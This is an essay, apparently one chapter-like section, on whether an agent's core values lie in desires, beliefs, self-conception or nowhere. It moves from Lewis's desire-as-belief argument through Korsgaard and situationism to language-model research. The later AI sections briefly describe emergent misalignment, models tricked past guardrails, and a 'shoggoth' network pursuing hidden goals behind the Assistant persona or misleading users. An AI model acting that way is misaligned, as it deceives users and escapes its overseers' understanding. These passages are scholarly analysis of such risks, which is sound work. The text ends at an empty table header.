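An opponent might answer that the cold desire is nothing more than the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis set out to show that this cannot be right, at least in one precise form. Let A be any proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let A° (read "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. Write C for how probable a rational agent takes something to be, and V for how much the agent wants it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument combines three claims:

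- Desire as belief: V(A) = C(A°). The agent wants A exactly as much as the agent believes that A is good.
- Invariance: learning that A is true does not change V(A).
- Bayesian updating: on learning E, the agent's new probability for X is the old probability of X given E, written C(X|E).

Suppose the agent learns A. If desire as belief holds both before and after, the desire for A was C(A°) and is now C(A°|A). By invariance, C(A°|A) = C(A°), so A and A° are independent. The probability that hiring Meane is good must not depend on whether Meane gets the job.

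Some agents satisfy this condition, but they can easily stop satisfying it. Suppose an agent gives A and A° a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so that the four possible combinations have a probability of 1/4 each. A reliable source then tells the agent that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each.

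| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that hiring Meane is good has risen to 2/3. Given that Meane gets the job, though, it is still 1/2, because only one of the two remaining cases in which Meane is hired is good. By desire as belief, the agent now wants Meane hired to degree 2/3 but would want it only to degree 1/2 on learning that it had happened, which violates invariance. An agent who keeps both principles would have to stop updating in the ordinary way, and Lewis thought it much more sensible to give up desire as belief.

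Loosening the equation so that desire and belief need only be nearly equal, or proportional, does not help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the gap between the two probabilities can be large and can go in either direction. For instance, if the source in our example had told the agent that A and A° were not both true, the probabilities would have been 1/3 and 0.

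### Price's version and Lewis's answer

Huw Price answered Lewis in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) by changing the equation to V(A) = C(A°|A). The agent now wants A to the degree that they believe A would be good, supposing A is true. In the table, that figure is 1/2 both before and after the news. If the agent then learns that Meane has the job, it stays at 1/2. Learning A can't change a figure that already supposes A, so invariance holds automatically.

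Lewis replied to Price in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), and Campbell reconstructs the reply in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017). Lewis argued that Price's equation, which he did not try to refute, amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He called this Desire by Necessity. If G is the same for everyone, rational agents who agree about the facts must also want the same things. Lewis's target had been a more modest view, on which an agent's beliefs fix what the agent wants but equally rational and well-informed agents can still differ in their values. He concluded that Price had defended "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

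Campbell thinks Lewis confused two claims here. The first is that every rational agent measures outcomes by the same standard of goodness. The second is that every rational agent has some standard, which may differ from one agent to the next. Only the first requires agents to converge, and Price could accept the second.

Campbell also attacks the original argument. He argues that if desire as belief is true, the probability of A° must always equal the probability that some good state of affairs obtains given A, so Lewis was not entitled to treat A and A° as separate propositions in his table. This defence is risky because Lewis had argued earlier that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. If he was right, A° does not exist. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument with a disputed premise. Price's equation avoids the difficulty because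 it includes the condition, so A° can be an ordinary proposition.

### What the result rules out

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reduce the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that an agent desires something exactly as strongly as the agent believes it is desirable. The second is that learning that the thing is true never changes how strongly the agent desires it. The third is that whether something is true and whether it is desirable are sometimes correlated in the agent's beliefs. Humeans reject the first claim, while a defender of desire as belief can reject either of the others.

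Bradley and List give up the third by treating every possibility as a pair, with one part for the physical facts and one for what is good. The probability of the pair is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes a purely evaluative belief, and desire as belief stays consistent with invariance. The news in the example above doesn't fit this model, because "Meane gets the job or it would be good if Meane did" mixes a factual proposition with an evaluative one.

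People do, however, treat facts as evidence about what is good. Someone who learns that thoughtful people on every side condemn a practice might reasonably think worse of it. Bradley and List would give up invariance for such cases. They imagine an athlete who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump, and who would therefore prefer athletic excellence to depend mostly on jumping. If the athlete learns that they are going to do well in the 100 metres, they may understandably prefer it to depend mostly on sprinting.

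Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue that invariance is incompatible with the decision theory Lewis used. On the usual interpretation, how much you want something is how welcome the news of it would be. News is less welcome the more probable it already was, which is why people who are almost certain to survive the day will not be thrilled to hear that they will. Lewis defended invariance by considering possibilities so detailed that they include how good they are. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that one can hold that desires match beliefs about the good without accepting such self-referential propositions.

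But they also reject the simple equation, using a counterexample. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. According to the equation, you should want to save both only slightly more than you want to save Ann, but most people would think saving both about twice as desirable. The equation takes account of how confident you are that something is good, but not of how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed instead that a rational person wants things in proportion to how good they expect them to be. He thought that Humeans and their opponents could both accept this. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, showed that Broome's thesis also fails in all but trivial cases when combined with three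 other conditions that he considers reasonable.

Hájek and Pettit suggest another way around Lewis's proof, which keeps A° fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", its content can change with the agent's attitudes, and the proof no longer applies. But this does little to support the view that judgement is the core, because a belief that merely reports approval comes after the approval.

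Lewis's argument therefore excludes a rational agent who updates in the Bayesian way, whose desire for each thing always equals the probability of one fixed proposition about its goodness, and whose desires never change on learning that the thing is so. It does not exclude judgements that cause desires, or desires that follow expected goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that the thesis Lewis attacks concerns what rationality requires, so his argument does not bear on what moves actual people. For the same reason, weak-willed people don't refute the thesis, and even a Humean could accept it.

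In Bradley and List's model, evaluative beliefs stay fixed no matter how many purely factual discoveries the agent makes, just as Hume's basic passions would. The two would behave differently only when the agent encountered an argument or testimony about what is good.

### Knowledge and values in language models

Language models are trained on many such arguments. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a model's knowledge and values are therefore not separate. A model learns to predict human writing, and people who write to inform or persuade usually try to be both correct and acceptable to their readers. The model therefore learns what is correct and what is acceptable together. For example, it is much more likely to continue "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" than with "OK". Heylighen thinks plans work the same way. A model asked to maximise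 paperclip production might suggest new materials, but it would not suggest human flesh, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step.

He argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The thesis conflicts with the strong view that Lewis found in Price, that rational agents with the same information want the same things, but it is compatible with Campbell's weaker reading, that each agent has its own standard.

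Heylighen also argues that intelligence cannot work without values to guide it. There are about 10^2000 ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so no computer could list them all and score each one against a goal. Something must pick out what is relevant from the start, and the difficulty of doing this is known as the frame problem. He says that living things use their values to do it, and that the values in language models come from people.

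That is a good argument against an agent that works out everything first and evaluates it afterwards, but it does not show that the values guiding the selection must be humane. Heylighen's own example of an impossible search is chess, with roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves. Yet chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades by estimating which positions are promising, judged only by the chance of winning. A paperclip maker would need similar estimates about factories and people. These would be far harder to learn, but they could guide paperclip production just as well.

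The argument from training also has a gap. Crime novels, trial records and histories contain many plans for murder and theft, though Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts would include any. If a model can simulate both the Assistant and a poisoner from one of these texts, as the persona account of Marks and colleagues implies, it must represent many values that the Assistant does not act on.

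Heylighen himself says that a model's goals come from its users, and he accepts that people can get around developers' guardrails. A model tricked into explaining how to make a bomb uses the same chemistry it uses to help a student, so the same knowledge can serve quite different ends.

His case is stronger as a claim about what usually happens than about what is possible. A model trained on human argument probably starts with many human values and many of people's reasons for them, and it may be hard to change one without disturbing the other. Bostrom's thesis allows for this because it does not address which combinations are likely. But a model that takes its values from argument may also change them in response to further argument. Heylighen notes that a model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values, and he considers this flexibility useful. It would be less useful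 in a hospital if a well-written memo from a drug company could change what an assistant counted as a good reason to sedate a patient.

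## The view that the core is how an agent conceives of itself

A night nurse might find no mistake in that memo, feel the appeal of a quiet ward, and still throw the memo away, thinking, "I'm a nurse, and we don't drug people to keep the corridor quiet." The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard believes that people's reasons come from such thoughts about who they are. She presented this view in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of 1992 lectures published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, and extended it in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009).

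### From an impulse to an identity

Korsgaard starts from the idea that people, unlike other animals, can attend to their own desires. A dog that wants food attends only to the food, and its desire determines what it does. Once a person attends to a desire, it no longer determines what they do. A man who notices that he wants to shout at his son can ask whether wanting to shout is any reason to do it, and he can't simply go ahead while he is still asking.

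Someone who asks whether a desire gives him a reason to act can't settle the matter by appealing to another desire, because he can ask the same question about that one. Korsgaard also denies that he can see that the desire is a reason, as he might see that it is strong, because she doesn't think the world contains reasons for people to discover. He needs a principle, a general rule about what to count as a reason, such as never frightening a child to get his own way. He must give himself this rule, because if someone else had imposed it, he could ask why he should obey it.

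Here Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, whose categorical imperative tells people to act only on rules that they could will as laws. But she thinks this leaves open how much a law has to cover. A person's rule could be to act on whatever desire comes along, or to serve their own interests over a whole life, but only a rule that all rational beings could agree to live by together gives us morality. She says the rule a person adopts depends on whether they think of themselves as a slave to their passions, the steward of their own interests, or a citizen in a community of all rational beings.

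Descriptions like these are practical identities. Most people have a jumble of them, such as friend, daughter, Catholic and citizen. Each makes some impulses count as reasons and rules out others. Korsgaard holds that obligations come from what an identity rules out. For example, when people say that a psychiatrist doesn't repeat what her patients tell her, they are understood to mean that she shouldn't. Someone who breaks the rules of a deeply important identity loses the description under which their life seemed worth living, which is why people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

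Korsgaard accepts that people sometimes act against what they endorse on reflection. She borrows a distinction between power and authority from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. Suppose the student who ought to be studying goes to the party. Their idea of themselves as a serious student lacked the power to keep them at home, but it still had authority, which they acknowledge by feeling guilty the next morning. Practical identity therefore captures what an agent endorses better than it explains what the agent does, because something else led the student to go to the party.

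### Holding oneself together

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard argues that acting on principle makes someone a single agent, and that people don't have a finished identity before they act. She imagines Jeremy, a student who keeps leaving activities half-finished because something else catches his eye. Jeremy is moved by his impulses and hardly acts at all. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, asks how a person could perform more than one self-creating action, since the first should already have created the self. The answer is that a self has to be maintained. A person stays one person by continuing to act on principles, just as a giraffe stays a giraffe by doing what giraffes do.

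If an agent's core is how it conceives of itself, the agent would be partly responsible for its own persistence. Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* replies to Derek Parfit, who argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She says that even if he is right, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent as whoever will have their body later.

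Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman shows what this involves. The nobleman is a socialist who plans to give up his estates one day, but he expects to be rich and conservative by then. He therefore draws up a plan to give them away that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, whatever his older self says. Korsgaard asks why, if his wife can hold him to the plan, he can't hold himself to it. In her view, he is predicting his future opinions as if they were somebody else's, when he should be asking now whether they are justified. This is good advice, and it shows how someone could keep an identity, but it gives little reason to expect that they will. A man who decides at twenty-five that conservative opinions are not justified may decide the opposite at sixty, after reflecting just as freely.

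### Neither a want nor an ordinary belief

A practical identity is different from a goal. Carlsmith points out in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics* that an artist doesn't normally paint in order to remain an artist. Being an artist makes painting worthwhile to that person, so an urge to paint counts as a reason to do it.

An agent's conception of itself also differs from an ordinary belief. Ana and Ruth both correctly believe that they are nurses, but only Ruth values herself as one. Ana sees nursing as a way to pay the rent, while Ruth would be ashamed to leave a frightened patient alone. If the hospital dismisses Ruth, she will have to give up a belief about her job, but she may still notice frightened strangers and feel that they are her concern.

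A Humean can reply that valuing yourself as a nurse is just wanting to be a good one. Byrnes already treats the smoker's wish to be a different kind of person as one more want. Korsgaard would say that people can step back from such a want, as they can from any other impulse. But they can also step back from being a nurse and ask whether to carry on, so she needs to explain why reflection can stop at an identity when it couldn't stop at a desire. She answers that when people deliberate, it is as if something over and above their desires makes the choice, and they regard the principle it chooses by as an expression of themselves. This is a fair description of how deliberating feels, but she concedes that to an observer it may look as if the strongest desire won, and her argument doesn't rule that out.

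### Dropping an identity, and having a bad one

Korsgaard says that even the identities people are born into give them reasons only if they choose to treat those identities as sources of reasons. Carlsmith asks what could guide that choice. He imagines a teenager from an atheist family who opens the household Bible, finds a passage in Matthew striking, and wonders whether to become a Christian. His present identity includes valuing science and the decline of religion, but he is asking whether he should keep valuing them. More information may not help either. A businessman who knows more about poverty than a social worker can still wonder whether he should care about it as the social worker does.

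If people have only their current identities to guide them, their choice of identity looks arbitrary, and a core that people can drop arbitrarily may not last long. Carlsmith suggests that Korsgaard weaken her claim that identities are voluntary. This seems right, since the mother in Frankfurt's example, who finds that she cannot give up her child, did not choose to be bound. But the more an identity binds people whether or not they choose it, the more it resembles what Frankfurt calls caring.

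Identities can also be vicious. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that, on Korsgaard's account, a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour would have an obligation to carry out a killing. Korsgaard tries to rule this out by arguing that anyone who treats a particular identity as a source of reasons must also value being human. Her reason is that nobody can act for reasons without some practical identity, and people have this need because they are human. She adds that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words, so people must value the humanity of others as well. *Deep Reflection* sides with her, arguing that people who act immorally have not reflected enough.

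The step to valuing humanity is hard to accept. People need oxygen to value anything, but they needn't value oxygen for its own sake. The Mafioso could similarly agree that only a reflective animal can have a code of honour, and still value only the code.

Chappell considers another defence, that wicked people are badly unified and therefore ineffectual. Hitler, for instance, got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon. Chappell suggests that the tragedies of history mostly happen when efficient, honest people do what the wicked tell them. But those efficient people seem to be well unified, and some of them surely valued themselves as loyal officials. This is a problem for Korsgaard's claim that identity leads to morality, but not for the claim that identity is the core, because an agent's stable values may be terrible.

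According to Downing, Cohen also objected that he could do something he thought wrong without going against his identity, and that doing so might even be typical of him. If so, some of his standards did not come from his idea of who he was.

### When the self-image is wrong

Justin White's *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023), describes a father who has promised to attend a family event but stays late at work. He may sincerely believe he balances work and family well because he has never noticed how many extra tasks he takes on. He may know that he works too much and be trying to change, or he may have given up trying. Or he may half know that he works too much and deny it whenever his family complains. If he says "That's not who I am", he might be resolving to change or avoiding a commitment to change.

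White distinguishes people's reflective practical identity, which is how they think of themselves, from their phenomenological identity, which shows in how the world looks to them. For example, an unanswered email stands out to a workaholic, but a child's homework does not. The two identities usually match, but they differ when people don't know themselves, are in denial, or are honestly trying to change.

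If the father is ignorant of his own habits, his self-image explains little beyond what he says about himself. His phenomenological identity explains much better why he stays late. But that identity consists of what he notices and what draws him, which is close to McDowell's ways of seeing and to the attention that a Humean would trace to caring. So once we allow for self-ignorance, the view that identity is the core is much less distinctive. His self-image matters most if he is trying to change, because it explains why staying late disappoints him and why he sometimes gets up and goes home.

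### Reasoning towards values one does not have

Agnes Callard, another American philosopher, asks how someone could set out to become a person with new values. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that people cannot do this by endorsing an identity in the way Korsgaard describes. Suppose a woman has three values and asks whether one of them is worth having. If she uses all three to decide, she relies on the value she is examining. If she sets it aside and asks whether someone with only the other two should adopt it, she is asking about someone other than herself. She may conclude that her values would fit together better if she cared about politics, but she would then know only that she ought to care, without yet caring.

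Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values the woman already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it does not, she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so she did not change herself.

Callard answers Strawson's dilemma with the idea of aspiration. A woman may take a class in classical music with only a faint sense that the music has value. She enjoys a little of what she hears, suspects that she is missing more, and works at listening. She understands part of her reason now, but the rest will be clear only to the person she is trying to become. Callard calls such a reason proleptic. The dilemma depends on the assumption that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, whereas Callard thinks that the aspirant tries to live up to a self who does not yet exist. This doesn't require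 the future to cause the past, because the woman's present desires and ideas get her to the class and her later self determines only what would count as success.

A banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and left Wall Street for clown school was not an aspirant in this sense, because he only had to stop doing what others expected. Aspirants depend on other people much more. A student learning to love music relies on a teacher, but can't leave the love of music to the teacher the way a patient can leave medical knowledge to a doctor.

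This is a convincing account of how adults come to love music or fine food, and it suggests that Carlsmith's teenager could go to church for a while and see what he learns. But people who join a cult may also start with an inkling, rely on others who are more certain, and say years later that they hadn't known what they were missing. Callard needs some way to distinguish learning to see a value from merely acquiring one. A follower of Sinhababu might add that the music student must have wanted all along to understand what other people enjoyed. Perhaps she did, but that curiosity would not explain why she still goes to concerts long after satisfying it.

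### The Assistant as a character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in February 2026, explains the behavior of AI assistants mainly by something like a self-conception. It holds that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the network can already enact. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give the reply in it, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. They explain emergent misalignment the same way, in which training a model to write insecure code leads it to express malice in unrelated conversations.

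A description alone can have the same kind of effect. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin replying to anyone. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

The Assistant also seems to inherit traits from human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that marks the Assistant's character in chat models. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

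If this is right, a description of who is speaking explains much of what a model writes, as Korsgaard would expect of a practical identity. But her account also requires someone who steps back from an impulse and endorses or rejects it. In the persona selection model, the description shapes the text because the network produces what the character described would probably write, and this could happen without any endorsement.

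### What might lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from, without choosing between them. On what they call the operating system view, all of it comes from the Assistant. The network is like a simulator with no aims of its own, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The opposite extreme is the shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that internet cartoonists draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has alien goals, plays the Assistant to serve them, and could stop playing it.

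On the less extreme router view, post-training may create a simple mechanism for choosing which character to enact. If developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the network might learn to enact a well-informed character who lies. Or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead users without any character lying to them.

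Another character might also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. This would matter if the actor used the part to advance its own goals, but not if it always stayed in character. Or the network might be producing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt without having planned to. If the operating system view is correct, a developer who fully understood the Assistant's values would know the system's goals. On most of the other views, the developer could still be surprised by what the system does.

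Marks and colleagues give two main reasons why the Assistant may account for most of this behaviour. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has, and reusing its ability to enact characters is a simple way to fit the training. But training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character, since other networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, with no human examples. Marks and colleagues accept this, and think that much more post-training could make the persona account less complete.

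One of their experiments tests the question in a user's lines rather than the Assistant's. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads means a dice probability, a task the model tends to prefer, and tails means a program to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the network before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

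Post-training had therefore done more than teach the network what the Assistant says in its own turns. But both extreme views can explain this result. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network enacts. Finding that the network consistently favours something the Assistant does not want would be more revealing.

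### Whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true

An actor can play Darwin without coming to share Darwin's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. The study used fifteen personas, made up of ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each persona, it compared 120 false statements that the person would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a luminiferous aether.

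To measure what a model represents as true, they trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, on its internal activity as it processed 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also made each model assert one of the persona's false beliefs, then either told it that many experts disagreed or asked it a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

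Sturgeon and colleagues' lightest methods for giving a model a persona were to describe it in the prompt or to supply biographical questions and answers. They also trained models on 300 answers in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and outlook. The model is trained first on answers that fit this description, then on introspective self-descriptions. For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment. The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model much weaker than today's best.

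| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers played its parts fluently, and gave the persona's identity 98 per cent of the time when asked about itself. But its truth scores hardly changed, and it often withdrew the persona's false claims while still speaking in character. It stood by 65 per cent of the claims that were true both in the persona's time and today, so it was not just giving in to pressure. Open Character Training had a deeper effect, and also raised the rate at which the model denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points.

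The figures for emergent misalignment are only loosely comparable, because those models were tested on different statements, and the shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. The scores only weakly predicted which claims the model would defend, with a correlation of 0.21.

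Still, a model can apparently take on an identity that governs nearly everything it says about itself while its beliefs about the world change little. How far this applies to the Assistant is unclear, because the experiments started with models that already played the Assistant and measured how much playing other characters changed them. They also tested factual beliefs rather than values. A comparable experiment on values would train a model to play someone with different aims, then test which aims it defended when challenged and acted on in new situations.

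## The view that there is no single core

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that a person has a lasting core of values. Hume, Scanlon and Korsgaard all expect one, though they disagree about what it is. The doubters point out that people who are generous in one setting can be mean in another, and that small features of a setting sometimes predict what people do better than anything known about their character. On this view, a nurse may be gentle on the ward, short-tempered at home and dishonest about expenses, without any one set of values that explains all three.

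### Situationism

The philosophers Gilbert Harman (in a 1999 paper) and John Doris (in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*) based this case on experiments in social psychology. Their position is called situationism. Doris rejects what he calls global traits, such as honesty that shows in every kind of situation where it matters. He accepts local traits, so a student might be reliably honest in exams but not with friends. Harman goes further and suspects that character traits, as people ordinarily think of them, may not exist.

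In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin planted a dime in the coin return for some of the 41 people they watched using telephone booths in shopping centres. As each caller left, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the other 25.

A year later, John Darley and Daniel Batson reported sending 40 students from Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. About 63 per cent of the students who thought they had time to spare offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The students' reasons for being religious, as measured by a questionnaire, did not predict who offered help.

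The dime experiment has replicated poorly. Isen and Levin found a similar effect in a second study, in which callers could post a letter that someone had left behind, but Blevins and Murphy in 1974 and Weyant and Clark in 1977 found no reliable effect. The seminary study had very few participants. Half of the students were on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan, and 53 per cent of them helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Darley and Batson treated this difference as insignificant, but Anthony Greenwald later argued that their data favoured a real effect. In 1978 Batson and colleagues found that hurrying reduced helping mainly when students believed that the experimenter badly needed them. Those students may have cared about both the man in the doorway and someone they had promised to help.

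Situationists also cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which have held up better. Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009 and found that 70 per cent of people were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. So situations can clearly have large effects on behaviour, even if finding a dime usually has little effect.

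These experiments mostly put different people in different situations, so they can't show whether any one person is inconsistent. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the same people repeatedly, giving thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one kind of test had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the same child's honesty in another, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But copying from an answer key had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with copying from a similar key six months later. This is good evidence for Doris's local traits, and his opponents also drew on it.

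### Stable patterns in changing behaviour

The psychologist Walter Mischel helped start the debate in 1968 by arguing that personality measures poorly predict behaviour in particular situations. He and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people differ in stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". With Jack Wright, they observed children at a summer camp for more than 150 hours each. Two boys could be equally aggressive overall, but one lashed out when other children teased him and the other when an adult warned him. For verbal aggression, a child's pattern on half of the occasions correlated with the pattern on the other half at 0.47 on average.

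Mischel and Shoda explained these patterns by a lasting network of goals, expectations, feelings and ways of interpreting events, in which different situations activate different parts. A boy who takes a warning as an insult will react differently from one who takes it as help, even if both want respect. So variation in someone's behavior can be evidence of something stable. But the network contains both wants and beliefs, and the patterns alone don't show which matter more.

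William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. He asked people several times a day, for about two weeks, how they had just been acting. Extraverts spent much of the day being quiet, and most people showed nearly the full range of behaviour. But the average level of a trait in half of a person's reports correlated at about 0.9 with the average in the other half. This is convincing evidence that people have lasting tendencies. It is much less useful for predicting whether a particular student will stop to help a particular man in a doorway, which was what interested the situationists.

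### Keeping one's rank over the years

Psychologists often measure long-term stability by checking whether people keep their rank on a trait. If Ana is more conscientious than Ruth at 30, is she still more conscientious at 37? *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and adjusted the results to an interval of 6.7 years. The correlation between the two measurements rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A later meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), pooled 189 newer samples with 178,503 people. It also found a rise in early life, but little further increase after 25.

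Values seem to be about as stable as traits. The master's thesis *Stability and change in values* (2010) combined the studies available then and found values more stable than traits, though more recent work puts the two close together. In the German panel data of *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, people's scores for openness to change correlated at 0.54 to 0.67 over intervals of about three and a half years. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings of someone's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own, which suggests that the stability doesn't come just from people repeating the same flattering answers about themselves.

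A person's most important values are especially stable. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) asked 2,875 Australian adults to pick the most and least important values from sets of five, and repeated the survey two years later. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, whereas the stability of a personality trait did not depend on how strong it was. Earlier work by Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour. The correlation between valuing tradition and behaving traditionally a year later was 0.63 near the top of the range of importance, but only 0.22 near the bottom. If people have a core, it may therefore consist of a few priorities, and their opinions about everything else may change.

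Rank is a limited measure, though, because everyone could become kinder without anyone changing rank. People do grow emotionally steadier as they age. Even with a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7, many individuals could also change a good deal.

### Whether a value is more than a pattern

All this evidence concerns patterns in what people say and do. The surface-account and the layer-account of valuing disagree about whether a value is anything more than such a pattern, and Jahn and Beck compare this disagreement with one about belief. A teacher might sincerely say that boys and girls can be equally good at maths, yet keep overrating the boys and underrating the girls. Eric Schwitzgebel, who identifies belief with a broad pattern of acting, thinking and feeling, would say that the teacher partly believes in equality and partly doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who identify beliefs with stored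 representations, would say that the teacher has two conflicting beliefs, one available when the teacher deliberates and another that guides behaviour in class.

The same choice arises about a seminary student who hurries past the groaning man. On the surface-account, he doesn't value helping strangers much if haste, a bad mood or a crowd usually stops him from helping them or worrying about them. On the layer-account, he may value it as much as anyone, because his hurry may only have blocked the usual effects of an inner state. The two accounts can disagree only about people whose tendencies and inner states don't match.

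The student did not help when he met someone who needed it, so a defender can't compare his tendency to help to the solubility of sugar in a dry cupboard, which has yet to be put in water. Jahn and Beck distinguish the tendency to respond to someone's needs from the tendency to respond to them when nothing is wrong with oneself. They admit that surface theorists can disagree about which tendency valuing requires. Whether the student values helping then depends on whether being late is a normal part of life or an excuse, and the surface account doesn't settle this.

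The layer-account makes it easy for people to flatter themselves, because it allows a sincere statement to count as strong evidence of a value that hardly ever affects their conduct. Jahn and Beck note that the surface-account encourages people to examine how they really act, but they add that someone who adopts it for this reason may examine their conduct and discover that they don't value self-examination.

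The layer-account has one advantage for finding a core. Saying that a woman tends to help strangers does little to explain why she helps them, whereas an inner state that produces the tendency could explain it. But that state might be a belief that strangers matter or a desire for their good. Jahn and Beck leave both possibilities open, so accepting the layer-account does not settle whether lasting values lie in wants or in beliefs.

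### Language models in different contexts

Researchers who test language models often use something like the surface-account. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait as a score for a model's replies to a range of inputs, and call the trait consistent if the score varies little from sample to sample. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed constant through a conversation in some contexts, while in others the model's replies mirrored its earlier behavior.

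Early tests also showed that irrelevant topics could change a model's answers. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a questionnaire after short conversations about chess, grammar, history, a joke or a poem. The questionnaire measures ten values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, tradition and power. When the models played no character, the most stable one ranked the ten values in similar orders after different topics, with a correlation of 0.84. When they played characters such as Gandalf, the researchers checked whether the characters kept their rank on each value. The best correlation was 0.43 for fictional characters and 0.50 for famous people, compared with 0.66 for young adults followed from age 20 to 28.

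Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best. Each model rated how similar it was to each of 40 people described in short portraits, on a six-point scale. It also chose between two actions that served different values in each of 1,613 scenarios. The models answered every question ten times in a fixed-choice format, then ten more times in free text. The table shows how often a model changed its fixed-choice answer at least once, and how often it took the same position in all ten free-text replies.

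| Model | Changed answer: portraits | Changed action: scenarios | Same position in free text: portraits | Same position in free text: scenarios |
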